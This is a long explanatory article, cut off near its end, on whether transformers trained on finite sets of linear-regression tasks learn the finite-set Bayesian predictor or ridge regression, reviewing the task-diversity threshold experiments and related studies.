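# Which prior does an in-context learner use: the finite set of pretraining tasks or the distribution that generated them?

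## What is a prior over tasks, and what do the two priors predict?

In-context learning is when a trained neural network works out a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, will usually translate the fourth. The network learns how to do this during training. In-context learning is hard to study in models of natural language because nobody can list the tasks in a web-sized body of text or calculate the best possible answer to a given prompt.

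In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on linear regression problems whose hidden vectors all came from a finite list. They then tested the networks on problems whose vector was not on the list. Much of the later work on the question uses this set-up. It is attractive because two formulas each have a good claim to be the ideal response to a prompt. Both apply Bayes' rule to the same examples with the same model of the noise. They differ only in the prior, which is the probability of each possible hidden vector before the first example.

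### The regression problem

A task is a hidden vector w with d components. A prompt for that task contains L pairs of an input xₖ and a target yₖ. The inputs are random vectors with d independent standard normal components, and each target is

yₖ = w·xₖ + εₖ,

where the noise εₖ is normal with mean zero and variance σ². One w generates every pair in the prompt, and the network never receives it. At each input xₖ the network outputs a guess at yₖ on the basis of the k − 1 complete pairs that came before. An attention mask blocks every position from the later ones, so a single pass yields L guesses, the first from no examples at all and the last from L − 1. In their main experiments Raventós and colleagues used d = 8, L = 16 and σ² = 0.25.

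Before training starts, the experimenter draws M task vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution and fixes them. Every training sequence uses one of the M, each with equal chance, together with new inputs and new noise, so only the task vectors repeat. The main runs took 500,000 steps of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences in all. That is two million sequences per task when M = 64, and still about 3,900 when M = 32,768.

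The training objective is the squared error of the guesses, averaged over all L positions. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) justify this averaging by arguing that many regression methods give the same answer once the prompt is long, so the early guesses carry most of the information about which method a network follows. Some theoretical work scores only the last guess, because one output is easier to analyse.

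### Why the best guess is a posterior mean

Suppose a predictor has read a context S, which consists of some complete pairs and a new input x, and outputs the number a. The target y is still uncertain, partly because of the noise and partly because several vectors w could have produced the examples. The expected squared error splits into two terms:

E[(a − y)² | S] = (a − E[y | S])² + Var(y | S).

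The second term does not depend on a, and the first vanishes when a equals the conditional mean of y. Since the noise at the new input has mean zero and is independent of everything in S, that mean is E[w | S]·x. The best guess is therefore the average of the hidden vector over its posterior distribution (its distribution given the examples), multiplied by x. This argument holds at each position separately, so a predictor that makes the best guess at every position also minimises the averaged loss.

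The argument leaves open which distribution w has in the first place. By Bayes' rule the posterior is proportional to

p(w) × Πⱼ exp(−(yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

The product on the right is the likelihood, which measures how well w fits the examples. The factor p(w) is the prior, for which we consider two candidates. The finite-set prior puts probability 1/M on each of the M training tasks and zero on every other vector. The generating prior is the standard Gaussian from which the experimenter drew those tasks.

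### The finite-set predictor

Write Rᵢ for the sum of squared residuals when task wᵢ is used to explain the examples. Under the finite-set prior every task starts with the same 1/M, which cancels, and the posterior mean becomes

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(−Rᵢ/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Rⱼ/2σ²).

This is a weighted average of the stored vectors, with more weight on those that fit the prompt better. Before any examples, it is the plain average of all M. Raventós and colleagues call it the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) call it the memorizing predictor in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* and find counterparts in other toy problems, where it has names such as "retrieval" in the literature. The word "memorizing" can mislead, because only the list of candidates is fixed across prompts. The predictor still uses the prompt, and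 no predictor could use it better if the task is on the list.

### Ridge regression

The generating prior has a density proportional to exp(−|w|²/2). Stack the example inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the targets in a vector y, and the product of prior and likelihood is proportional to

exp(−[ |y − Xw|² + σ²|w|² ] / 2σ²).

The bracket is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian, and the mean of a Gaussian sits at its peak. The peak is the vector that makes the bracket smallest. Setting the gradient to zero gives (XᵀX + σ²I)w = Xᵀy, and hence

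ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

This is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares plus a penalty on the squared length of w. Analysts usually tune the weight of the penalty, but here it must equal the noise variance because the prior has unit variance in every direction. Before the first example, the estimate is the zero vector. The formula doesn't depend on the M training tasks, so it works equally well on a task that no training sequence used.

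Neither formula involves training. Both take the noise variance as given, and the finite-set formula also takes the M vectors as given. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the pair as benchmarks with "oracle knowledge" of the statistics. A network starts without this knowledge and has to learn whatever it uses from the training sequences.

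### Two stored tasks in one dimension

Suppose d = 1, σ² = 0.25, and the training set contains only two tasks, −0.5 and 1.5. The prompt contains one example, with x = 1 and y = 0.6.

The residual is 1.1 for the task −0.5 and −0.9 for the task 1.5, so the squared residuals are 1.21 and 0.81. Dividing these by 2σ² = 0.5 and negating gives exponents of −2.42 and −1.62, so the second task is exp(0.8), or about 2.2, times as likely as the first. Its weight is 0.69, and the finite-set estimate is 0.69 × 1.5 + 0.31 × (−0.5) = 0.88. Ridge regression gives 0.6/(1 + 0.25) = 0.48.

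Now let the same example occur again and again.

| Identical examples | Weight on task 1.5 | Finite-set estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.42 | 0.56 |
| 16 | over 0.9999 | 1.50 | 0.59 |

Every repetition multiplies the odds by another 2.2, and the finite-set estimate approaches the nearest stored task. The ridge estimate approaches 0.6, where the data are. If the true task is 0.6, more evidence makes the finite-set estimate worse, with its error growing from 0.28 after one example to 0.82 after four. The finite-set estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If y had been 0.4, a change of 0.2, the estimate after four examples would have been −0.42, a change of 1.84. The ridge estimate would have changed by 0.19.

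The finite-set estimate is more accurate when the true task is on the list. If the true task is 1.5 and one noiseless example has x = 1 and y = 1.5, the finite-set estimate is 1.499, while the ridge estimate is 1.2 because the penalty pulls it towards zero. The training data contain only prompts from tasks on the list.

### How fast the predictors converge as M grows

The two predictors have little in common when there are two stored tasks, but they agree when there are very many. The finite-set estimate is a ratio of two sums over the M tasks, which are drawn independently from the Gaussian. By the law of large numbers, each sum divided by M approaches the corresponding integral over the Gaussian, and the ratio of these integrals is the ridge estimate. Carroll and colleagues state that, for any fixed context, the finite-set estimate converges to the ridge estimate with probability one as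 M goes to infinity.

The finite-set predictor is importance sampling with M samples: it approximates an average over the posterior by drawing samples from the prior and weighting each by its likelihood. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions the number of samples needed is about exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. D measures, in nats (units of natural logarithm), how much the evidence has narrowed down the possible tasks. If M is far smaller than exp(D), the estimates of some averages will be badly wrong.

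For regression with a Gaussian prior, D is the average of ½ log det(I + XᵀX/σ²) over prompts. With d = 8 and σ² = 0.25, D is about 1.7 nats after one example, 6.3 after four and 15 after fifteen. These values correspond to roughly 5, 500 and three million tasks, each uncertain by up to a factor of about ten. A training set of a thousand tasks is therefore as good as the whole Gaussian for a prompt with two or three examples, but far too small to match it for a full prompt.

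Dimension and noise both matter a lot. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, worked out the linear-Gaussian case with a related measure of divergence. Their formula implies that when a prompt has at least d examples and the noise is small, halving the noise's standard deviation multiplies the necessary number of samples by about 2ᵈ, or 256 in eight dimensions. Raventós and colleagues tested the effect of dimension directly. They fixed M at 2²⁰ (about a million) tasks, kept the signal-to-noise ratio constant, and found that the difference between the two predictors' outputs on new tasks grew as d increased from 8 to 32.

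Lu and colleagues analyzed an infinitely long prompt from a new task. In this limit, the finite-set predictor returns the stored vector closest to the true one, as in the bottom row of the table, so its error depends on how densely M points cover a sphere in d dimensions. They calculate that the excess error shrinks in proportion to M raised to the power −2/(d − 1). Halving it therefore takes about eleven times as many tasks in eight dimensions and 2⁴⁹·⁵ times as many in a hundred. The two predictors give the same answers on long prompts from new tasks only when M is very large or d is very small.

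### Choosing from a list and estimating from scratch

On prompts from the training tasks, by contrast, the gap between the two predictors closes as the prompt grows, because the finite-set predictor settles on the right vector and ridge regression estimates the same vector ever more accurately. Carroll and colleagues note that both estimates are consistent in this case and differ most at early positions, especially while the number of examples is below d.

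This is because the two predictors solve problems of different sizes. Suppose the prompt comes from stored task w. Each example adds, on average, |w − w′|²/2σ² nats to the log-odds of w against another stored task w′. This average is the same for every example, so the weight on w′ falls exponentially with the number of examples. For tasks −0.5 and 1.5 with σ² = 0.25, the rate is 8 nats per example, whereas the off-list observation y = 0.6 supplied only 0.8. The evidence for w has to outweigh all M − 1 other tasks together, each with the same prior weight as w, which takes about log M nats. Doubling the number of tasks therefore adds 0.69 nats, whatever the dimension.

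Ridge regression estimates d unknown numbers. With fewer than d examples, the prompt contains no information about some directions, and the estimate stays at zero in those directions. With four examples in eight dimensions, they account for half the variance of w·x on average. When the number of examples n is much larger than d, the squared error on top of the noise falls roughly as dσ²/n. The number of examples therefore has to grow in proportion to d, a standard result that Lu and colleagues build into their theory.

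*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the same contrast in a related problem, where each task is a probability distribution over a vocabulary and the prompt is a string of tokens drawn from it. The context length needed to identify one of M known distributions grows as log M, whereas estimating an unknown distribution with k free parameters from n tokens leaves an excess loss of about k/2n. Dividing the regression rate dσ²/n by 2σ², which converts squared error into nats, gives the same form, d/2n.

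On training tasks, the predictors therefore disagree most when the prompt has enough evidence to single out one of M vectors but too little to estimate d numbers. This happens early in the prompt, but not at the first guess. With no examples, one predictor's estimate is the average of the stored vectors and the other's is zero, and these are close unless M is small. Carroll and colleagues, with d = 8, found that the losses varied most across values of M within the first five positions, and that positions three to five contributed most to the axis of variation that separates the two predictors.

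### Measuring which predictor a network resembles

This literature relies mainly on two losses and a set of distances. The training-task loss is the average squared error on fresh prompts from the M training tasks. Because the inputs and noise are new, this is a test error, and a low value does not mean that the network has stored particular training sequences. The new-task loss is the same average over prompts whose w is newly drawn from the generating prior. The finite-set predictor has the lowest possible training-task loss, and ridge regression has the lowest possible new-task loss. Lu and colleagues point out that ridge regression has the same value for both losses, averaged over the draw of the task set, because its formula does not depend on which tasks are in the set. A gap between a network's two losses is therefore a sign that it relies on the set of training tasks.

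A loss does not show which answers a network gives, so Raventós and colleagues also compare outputs directly. Their measure is the mean squared distance between the network's guess and a benchmark's guess,

Δ = E[ (1/Ld) Σₖ (network's guess at yₖ − benchmark's guess at yₖ)² ],

with the average running over prompts from either the training tasks or new ones. Two benchmarks and two kinds of prompt make four numbers. Two of them repeat the losses in another form. By the splitting of the squared error above, a network's training-task loss exceeds its minimum by exactly d times its distance from the finite-set predictor on training tasks. Its new-task loss exceeds that minimum by d times its distance from ridge regression on new tasks. The remaining two distances are new information, since a network can lose accuracy in many directions and only one of them leads to the other benchmark.

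Wurgaft and colleagues summarize the comparison as one relative distance. They subtract the network's distance to the finite-set predictor from its distance to the generating-prior predictor, divide by the distance between the two predictors, and rescale so that 0 means agreement with the generating-prior predictor and 1 means agreement with the finite-set predictor. In the one-example prompt above, where the generating-prior predictor answers 0.48 and the finite-set predictor answers 0.88, a network that answered 0.58 would score 0.25. The score is useful for mapping results across many training runs. But a network can score 0.5 either because it is halfway between the predictors or because it is equally far from both without being between them, so the score should be read alongside the absolute distances, which they also report.

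### The puzzle

Ridge regression's loss on the training tasks exceeds the minimum by d times its distance from the finite-set predictor on those tasks, and for finite M that distance is never zero. Part of the gap arises before any example is seen, when ridge regression predicts zero and the finite-set predictor uses the average of the stored vectors, w̄. This difference adds |w̄|² to the squared error at that position. The expected addition is d/M, which shrinks as M grows, from 0.125 for 64 tasks in eight dimensions to 0.00024 for 32,768. Carroll and colleagues conclude more generally that at every finite M a predictor can still lower its expected training loss by specialising to the stored tasks, but that doing so raises its loss on all others.

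The finite-set predictor thus has a lower training loss than ridge regression at every M. Yet transformers trained on enough tasks match ridge regression. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call this kind of generalization "rather paradoxical", because the optimal solution for the training objective treats every prompt as coming from one of the training tasks, or from a mixture of several plausible ones.

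The finite-set predictor does better than any other on fresh examples from the M pretraining tasks, so it is not overfitted in the ordinary sense. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh ones from the same source, and more data usually fixes this. By that standard, ridge regression underfits, and more sequences from the same M tasks only strengthen the evidence against it. A network that behaves like ridge regression might lack the capacity to store M vectors, or might not have trained long enough to find them. Wurgaft and colleagues observe that this would explain only why the network misses the optimum. It would not explain why, of the many suboptimal predictors, the network learns the one that is optimal for the Gaussian that generated the tasks, when its training included only M draws from that distribution.

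## What changes as the number of training tasks grows?

Transformers learn the finite-set predictor when there are few training tasks. The puzzle appears only as the number of tasks, M, grows, so Raventós and colleagues varied M over many powers of two, up to 2²⁰ (about a million), and kept the rest of the training the same.

### The experiment

Their main network, the base model, is a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It has eight layers with two attention heads each and uses 128 numbers to represent each position in the prompt, for a total of about 1.6 million weights in the layers. The regression problem and the length of training are as described above, and each training step uses 256 sequences (the batch size). The learning rate rose steadily for the first half of a run and fell for the second half. Raventós and colleagues tried three peak values and kept the largest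 at which training stayed stable.

The total number of sequences was the same at every M, so a network trained on more tasks had fewer sequences per task. Any comparison between two values of M therefore changes both the number of tasks and the number of sequences per task.

### From 64 tasks to 32,768

Up to about 2⁶ = 64 training tasks, the base model's loss on those tasks stays close to that of the finite-set predictor, which minimizes the training objective. The model's loss on new tasks is far above that of ridge regression.

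Above 64 tasks, the network's loss on the training tasks starts to exceed the minimum, and its losses on both training and new tasks move towards those of ridge regression. It does much better than the finite-set predictor on new tasks.

The finite-set predictor also approaches ridge regression as M grows, for the reasons given in the previous section, but much more slowly than the network does. At 2¹⁵ tasks, it is still clearly worse than ridge regression on new tasks, while the network is about as good as ridge regression. The network's performance therefore can't be explained by the set of pretraining tasks being so large that the two predictors give the same answers.

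The loss curves are smooth and don't show a single value of M at which the network changes its method. At 1,024 tasks, for example, the network's losses lie between those of the two predictors. The network could be approaching the finite-set predictor but have seen too little data to reach it, or it could be approaching ridge regression. The losses from one set of runs can't distinguish these cases.

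### How to find the threshold

Raventós and colleagues added training data to test whether a network falls short of the finite-set predictor only because it has seen too few sequences. If so, more sequences from the same M tasks should bring it closer to that predictor and further from ridge regression. This should happen at every M, because each additional sequence comes from one of those M tasks.

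For each M, they trained the base model again with 512 and with 1,024 sequences per step, still for 500,000 steps. This doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per task without adding tasks. They then measured the distance between each network's predictions and those of ridge regression on new tasks, and plotted it against M with one curve for each of the three batch sizes.

The expectation holds for M from 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴. Networks trained on more data are further from ridge regression, on both training tasks and new ones, and closer to the finite-set predictor on training tasks. The last effect is small near the top of this range, so an appendix replots it on a linear scale to make it visible. At 2¹⁵ tasks and above, the order reverses, and the networks trained on the most data are the closest to ridge regression. The task-diversity threshold is the point where the curves cross, between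 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768) tasks.

A larger batch also makes each training step less noisy, which could itself affect the results. Raventós and colleagues therefore went back to 256 sequences per step and doubled the number of steps to a million. The curves crossed in the same place. They also held the total amount of data fixed, using batches of 128, 256 and 512 for a million, 500,000 and 250,000 steps, respectively. The three versions ended up at the same distances from both predictors at every M. Within this range, the results therefore depend on the total number of sequences. For their remaining experiments, they defined the threshold as the point where the curves for batch sizes 256 and 512 cross, because using larger batches is faster than training for more steps.

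The method resembles finite-size scaling in physics. A phase transition, such as the loss of magnetism in a heated magnet, looks gradual in a small sample and becomes more abrupt as the sample grows, and the curves for samples of different sizes cross near the transition. Raventós and colleagues infer that the smooth change in their losses would likewise become a jump if the number of sequences per task grew without limit. The crossing is well supported, since they found it in two ways, but they extrapolated the jump from a fourfold increase in data.

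The test measures the network's distance to ridge regression. Above the threshold, additional data stops increasing this distance, but that doesn't imply that it moves the network away from the finite-set predictor. A network that copies ridge regression imperfectly makes errors unrelated to either predictor, and if more training removes these errors, the network can get closer to both predictors at once.

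### Two different changes

The threshold is several hundred times higher than the roughly 64 tasks at which the network's losses begin to differ from those of the finite-set predictor. The two are easy to confuse because both mark a change from one predictor to the other as M grows.

The network trained on 1,024 tasks beats the finite-set predictor on new tasks by a wide margin, but training it on more sequences from the same tasks makes it less like ridge regression on new tasks. Its losses alone could therefore mislead someone into expecting it to generalise better with more training. Networks stop following the finite-set predictor near 64 tasks, but this point depends on the amount of training data, and with more data they would follow it to a higher M. Above the threshold, more data no longer moves the network toward the finite-set predictor, at least for the amounts that Raventós and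 colleagues tried.

Raventós and colleagues conclude that a larger data set can damage a language model's in-context learning of new tasks if it doesn't also contain more kinds of task. This is true of the regression networks below the threshold, but it is a conjecture for language models because, as they acknowledge, it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks and count them.

### Tasks halfway between two training tasks

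New-task loss is an average over random tasks, so it gives little information about where a network fails. Raventós and colleagues therefore also tested the base model along paths between pairs of training tasks. They mixed the two tasks' vectors, wᵢ and wⱼ, in proportions α and 1 − α, then rescaled the mixture to the average of their lengths. Without rescaling, vectors near the middle of the path would be unusually short, which would make their targets smaller and easier to predict. They averaged the loss at each α over many pairs.

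With 32 training tasks, the network's loss follows that of the finite-set predictor along the whole path. The loss is low at both ends, where the task is one of the training tasks, and high in the middle. With 1,024 tasks, the network does better than the finite-set predictor in the middle but worse than ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks, just above the threshold, it does as well as ridge regression even at the midpoint. The finite-set predictor fails in the middle in all three cases.

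With 32,768 training tasks in eight dimensions, the midpoints are about as new as any random task. Raventós and colleagues describe them as fundamentally new tasks, far from the ones in training. They are far from the two ends of the path, but not so far from all the other training tasks. A typical task vector has a length of about 2.8, and its nearest neighbour among that many Gaussian vectors is usually a little under one unit away. The test does show directly how strongly the stored tasks influence the network. At 32 tasks, the network's accuracy depends heavily on whether the prompt comes from one of them, and at 32,768 this dependence has gone.

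### Dimension

If the network needed enough tasks to cover the space of possible ones, as the finite-set predictor does, the threshold should rise steeply with the dimension d. Raventós and colleagues repeated the experiment in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, using prompts of 2d pairs and increasing the noise variance to keep the signal 32 times as strong as the noise. They also used a larger network, with 12 layers, four attention heads and 256 numbers per position, because the comparison makes sense only if the network can perform ridge regression in 32 dimensions.

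The table compares their thresholds with the number of tasks the finite-set predictor itself would need to match ridge regression on a full prompt. The last column uses the importance-sampling estimate from the previous section, exp(D), which is accurate only to within a factor of about ten.

| d | Pairs per prompt | Noise variance | Network's threshold | Tasks the finite-set predictor would need |
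|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 0.25 | about 2¹⁴ | about 3 million |
| 16 | 32 | 0.5 | about 2¹⁵ | about 10¹³ |
| 32 | 64 | 1 | about 2¹⁶ | about 10²⁷ |

(An appendix to the paper gives the noise variances as 0.5, 0.707 and 1. These must be standard deviations, as otherwise the ratio of signal to noise would not be constant.)

The threshold roughly doubles when the dimension doubles. Three values, each known only to within a factor of about two, can't establish that the growth is exactly linear, but they do show that it is very different from the growth in the last column. At 2²⁰ tasks, which is above the threshold in every dimension tested, the network's distance from ridge regression hardly depended on d, unlike the finite-set predictor's.

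This is perhaps the most informative of the experiments. In 32 dimensions, 2¹⁶ tasks sample the Gaussian so sparsely that no predictor that treats them as the only possible tasks could come close to ridge regression on new ones. The network therefore can't have learned the space of tasks by storing points close enough together to cover it.

### Weight decay, width and depth

The remaining experiments varied the network and its training. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which favours solutions with small weights. Raventós and colleagues increased it over three orders of magnitude, and the threshold fell each time. But more weight decay also made the networks above the threshold worse, moving their guesses further from ridge regression. The main experiments used no weight decay, and Raventós and colleagues suggest that some implicit preference of the training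 process might have a similar effect there. The weight decay experiment makes this plausible but doesn't identify the preference.

A small model, with four layers and 64 numbers per position, has a threshold of about 2¹¹·⁵, or roughly 2,900 tasks, and is less accurate overall. Making the small model wider or deeper raises the threshold, but making the base model wider does not.

A larger network can approximate the finite-set predictor for longer lists of tasks, so it makes sense that more tasks are needed before additional data stops moving it toward that predictor. But memory capacity alone does not seem to explain the threshold. The base model has about eight times as many weights in its layers as the small one and a threshold about eight times as high, yet making the base model wider did not raise its threshold further. Raventós and colleagues think that capacity limits the small model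 but not the base model.

Limited storage alone is a poor explanation for the base model's behavior. The vectors for 2¹⁵ tasks in eight dimensions contain 262,144 numbers, about a sixth of the number of weights in the model's layers. This count doesn't prove that the finite-set predictor would fit, because the network also needs capacity to compare every stored vector with the prompt. But the network also doesn't behave as if it had stored the tasks imprecisely, since above 2¹³ tasks it does better on new ones than a finite-set predictor with optimally blurred tasks.

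### Loss barriers

The experiments so far compare networks' outputs. Raventós and colleagues also compared the weights of small models. At each M they trained four networks that shared initial weights, inputs and noise and differed only in the random draw of the tasks. They trained four more with unlimited tasks, drawing a new task vector from the Gaussian for every sequence. Ridge regression minimises the training loss for these four, so they serve as a reference for networks whose training favours ridge regression.

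They then took one network with weights θ₁ from the finite runs and one with weights θ₂ from the unlimited runs, averaged the two sets of weights, and calculated

barrier = 𝓛((θ₁ + θ₂)/2) − ½[𝓛(θ₁) + 𝓛(θ₂)],

where 𝓛 is the training loss for the M tasks of the finite network. If both networks lie in the same valley of the loss, the average should be about as good as the two originals, and the barrier should be small. If they lie in different valleys, the average usually lands on the ridge between them and performs badly. For each M there are 16 such pairs, and the six pairs among the unlimited networks provide a baseline.

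The barriers are large for M below about 2¹³ and small above it. As M grows, the weights of networks trained on M tasks also get closer to those of networks trained on unlimited tasks. Raventós and colleagues take this as further evidence that networks above the threshold find much the same solution as those trained on unlimited tasks.

The agreement with the threshold is only approximate. For the small model, the threshold is near 2¹¹·⁵ tasks, but the barriers vanish near 2¹³. Between roughly 3,000 and 8,000 tasks, more data already brings the network closer to ridge regression, although a barrier remains. A barrier on the straight line between two networks also doesn't rule out a curved path of low loss. Some decline in the barriers was expected anyway, because the two training problems become more alike as M grows and the networks start from the same weights. The test supports the view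 that the networks have found similar solutions, but it is weak evidence for a sudden change at the threshold.

### The transition in other networks

The change from the finite-set predictor to ridge regression is easy to reproduce. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) reported it soon afterwards, including a middle range of M in which a network first approaches ridge regression and later moves away from it. Wurgaft and colleagues found the change in transformers of a different design, GPT-NeoX, with 32 examples per prompt. They also found its counterpart in two other problems. In one, each task is an urn with its own mixture of coloured balls, and the network predicts the next ball from those drawn so far. In the other, the network classifies noisy items using labelled ones in the prompt.

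A network can switch from the finite-set predictor to ridge regression without attention. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024) compares transformers with multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks that receive the whole prompt as one long vector, and with MLP-Mixers, which alternate between combining numbers within a position and across positions. In eight dimensions, all three followed the finite-set predictor at small M and switched quickly to ridge regression as M grew, the transformer at a somewhat smaller M than the other two. Turnbull and Simon got a similar result from an even simpler network, with random internal features that stay fixed during training. It follows the finite-set predictor only up to about four tasks and gets close to ridge regression, without quite reaching it, by about 64.

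In networks with linear attention, a simplified form that is easier to analyse, Lu and colleagues found that the gap between new-task and training-task error begins to fall sharply when M passes d. In eight dimensions that would mean eight tasks, about two thousand times fewer than the base model's threshold. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found the same transition at M = d when the training tasks vary more in some directions than in others. Some change at this point is to be expected, because fewer than d vectors leave some directions without any task. But Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention can't express the finite-set predictor. Its transition therefore can't be a choice between the two predictors, and we can't infer from it when a transformer would make that choice.

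### Why the numbers do not carry over

The threshold varies widely even between transformers trained on nearly the same problem. Carroll and colleagues used the same eight dimensions and 16 pairs as Raventós and colleagues, and a similar total of 154 million sequences. Their trained networks matched the finite-set predictor up to 128 tasks and ridge regression from 362, whereas Raventós and colleagues found their threshold at task counts at least 45 times higher than 362. Carroll and colleagues' network had two layers instead of eight, but it was four times as wide and had 2.65 million parameters, so from parameter count alone one would have expected a higher threshold. The noise variance was also half as large, and the batch size and learning rate were different. Carroll and colleagues warn that some of their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

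The difference arises partly because Carroll and colleagues classified networks by their state at the end of training, whereas Raventós and colleagues asked in which direction more data would move them. Carroll and colleagues report that the loss on new tasks was lowest at step 39,900 of 150,000 for the network trained on 724 tasks, and at step 145,300 for the one trained on 1,024. If the rise in loss after the minimum isn't just fluctuation, the 724-task network was still moving slowly away from ridge regression when training ended, and a test of direction would put the threshold closer to 1,000 tasks.

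Other studies set a fixed limit on the error. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained ten-layer transformers on between 4 and 2,048 ten-dimensional tasks, and counted a network as generalising if its loss was below one hundredth of the largest possible value. By this standard, 2,048 tasks were enough when they were spread widely over the sphere of possible tasks, and the number required depended on the spread. The base model of Raventós and colleagues also does well on new tasks when trained on 2,048 tasks, although that number is far below the model's threshold.

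Set-ups with the same listed parameters can also be different problems. Turnbull and Simon use eight dimensions, 15 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, as in the original experiment, but their inputs have a variance of 1/8 in each direction instead of 1. This makes their signal four times as strong as the noise, rather than 32 times. By the estimate used in the table above, the finite-set predictor would then match ridge regression on a full prompt at about 2,000 training tasks, compared with three million in the original problem, so every transition should occur at a smaller number of tasks, whatever the network.

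The value of M at which networks change from one predictor to the other also depends on how long they are trained. Wurgaft and colleagues mapped the relative distance between the two predictors over M and the number of training steps, and found two regions whose boundary depends on both. Cagnetta and Christensen derive a threshold for their topic model by comparing the amounts of data needed to learn each solution, and this threshold also depends on the details of the set-up.

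*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of the amount of data per task, in a problem other than regression. In one test, a group of rarer tasks shared a fixed total amount of data, so each task got less as their number grew. The network stopped retrieving stored tasks at about 2⁵ tasks when its width was 32 and at about 2⁸·⁶ when its width was 512. When every task kept the same share of the data, the network still retrieved stored tasks at 2⁸ tasks, the largest number in that test. The paper concludes that the shrinking amount of data per task drives the transition, not the number of tasks.

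The regression experiment has the same confound because its total amount of data was also fixed, but its larger batches allow a partial check. With 2¹⁴ tasks, increasing the batch size from 256 to 512 raises the number of sequences per task from about 7,800 to 15,600, and the network moves away from ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ tasks, increasing the batch size from 512 to 1,024 raises the number of sequences per task by the same amount, but the network moves closer to ridge regression. Data per task therefore can't be the only thing that determines the direction, though it might still do so if a network trained on more tasks needs more sequences per task before it starts to specialise.

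## What changes during training when the tasks are fixed?

In regression at intermediate M, a network usually comes close to ridge regression first, then moves to the finite-set predictor with further training on the same tasks. Carroll and colleagues call this transient ridge. Increasing the number of training tasks has the opposite effect, moving the finished network from the finite-set predictor to ridge regression.

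Wurgaft and colleagues mapped how networks' predictions vary with M and the number of training steps. At a fixed number of steps, networks with larger M are closer to the generating-prior predictor. At a fixed, intermediate M, networks start closer to the generating-prior predictor and end closer to the finite-set predictor. Both trends appear in all three of their problems. They are compatible because a larger M delays the departure from ridge regression, so at any given step only the networks with few tasks have already moved away from it.

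Training also has a stage before ridge regression. In an earlier study that shares some authors with Carroll and colleagues' paper, networks trained on unlimited tasks first learned to guess roughly zero for every prompt and only later began to use the examples. When M is very small, the network goes to the finite-set predictor without coming near ridge regression.

None of the transformer studies of regression by Raventós, Panwar, Carroll, Wurgaft and their colleagues reports a run that matched the finite-set predictor first and ridge regression later. The closest result is Turnbull and Simon's for kernel machines, which are predictors with fixed internal features, but they vary the amount of data rather than the training time. With very little data, these machines learn the mean of the training tasks. With more data they learn something close to ridge regression, and eventually the finite-set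 predictor. The mean depends on the training set, but the same mean is used for every prompt, so at that stage the predictor isn't choosing among the M tasks.

The better-known phenomenon of grokking happens in the opposite order. A transformer learning modular arithmetic can first memorize the answers in its training set and, much later, learn the rule that produces them. That rule fits the training data as well as the memorized answers do. Here, however, ridge regression fits the training tasks less well than the finite-set predictor at every finite M, so a network would have to increase its training loss to move from the finite-set predictor to ridge regression.

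### In-context learning that fades

The precedent for transient ridge comes from image classification. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave a 12-layer transformer eight labeled images of handwritten characters, then a ninth to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and three showed one other character. The dataset had 1,600 characters, with 20 images of each.

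Each character had the same label in every training sequence, so the network could answer by copying the label of a matching image in the prompt or by remembering each character's label. Singh and colleagues call the second method in-weights learning. To test for copying, they gave two characters the labels 0 and 1 at random, so remembered labels were useless and a network that couldn't copy would be right 50% of the time. To test for memory, they used prompts in which no image matched the last one.

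Copying emerged, peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling and accuracy on the memory test slowly rose. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so it covered only the period when in-context learning was improving.

Depth had no consistent effect on the decline in copying, but with more characters, copying peaked higher and faded more slowly. To separate this from the effect of having more images, Singh and colleagues compared two data sets of 256,000 images each, one with 12,800 characters and the other with 1,600. Copying lasted longer with 12,800. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline altogether within the training lengths they tried, but too strong a penalty brought the decline back without improving memory.

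Classification resembles regression closely, but not completely. In-weights learning doesn't need the labelled examples, whereas the finite-set predictor uses them to identify which stored task they come from. A regression network that moves to the finite-set predictor therefore still learns in context, but it becomes less accurate on tasks it hasn't stored. In classification, it is odd that a network gives up copying, because copying is enough to solve the training problem. A regression network lowers its training loss by moving away from ridge regression, so the odd thing is that it approaches ridge regression in the first place.

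### Forgetting in regression

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, found the corresponding effect in regression and called it forgetting. They used the set-up of Raventós and colleagues' base model, trained one network for each power of two from 2 to 2²⁰ tasks, and tracked the losses on training tasks and new tasks throughout training.

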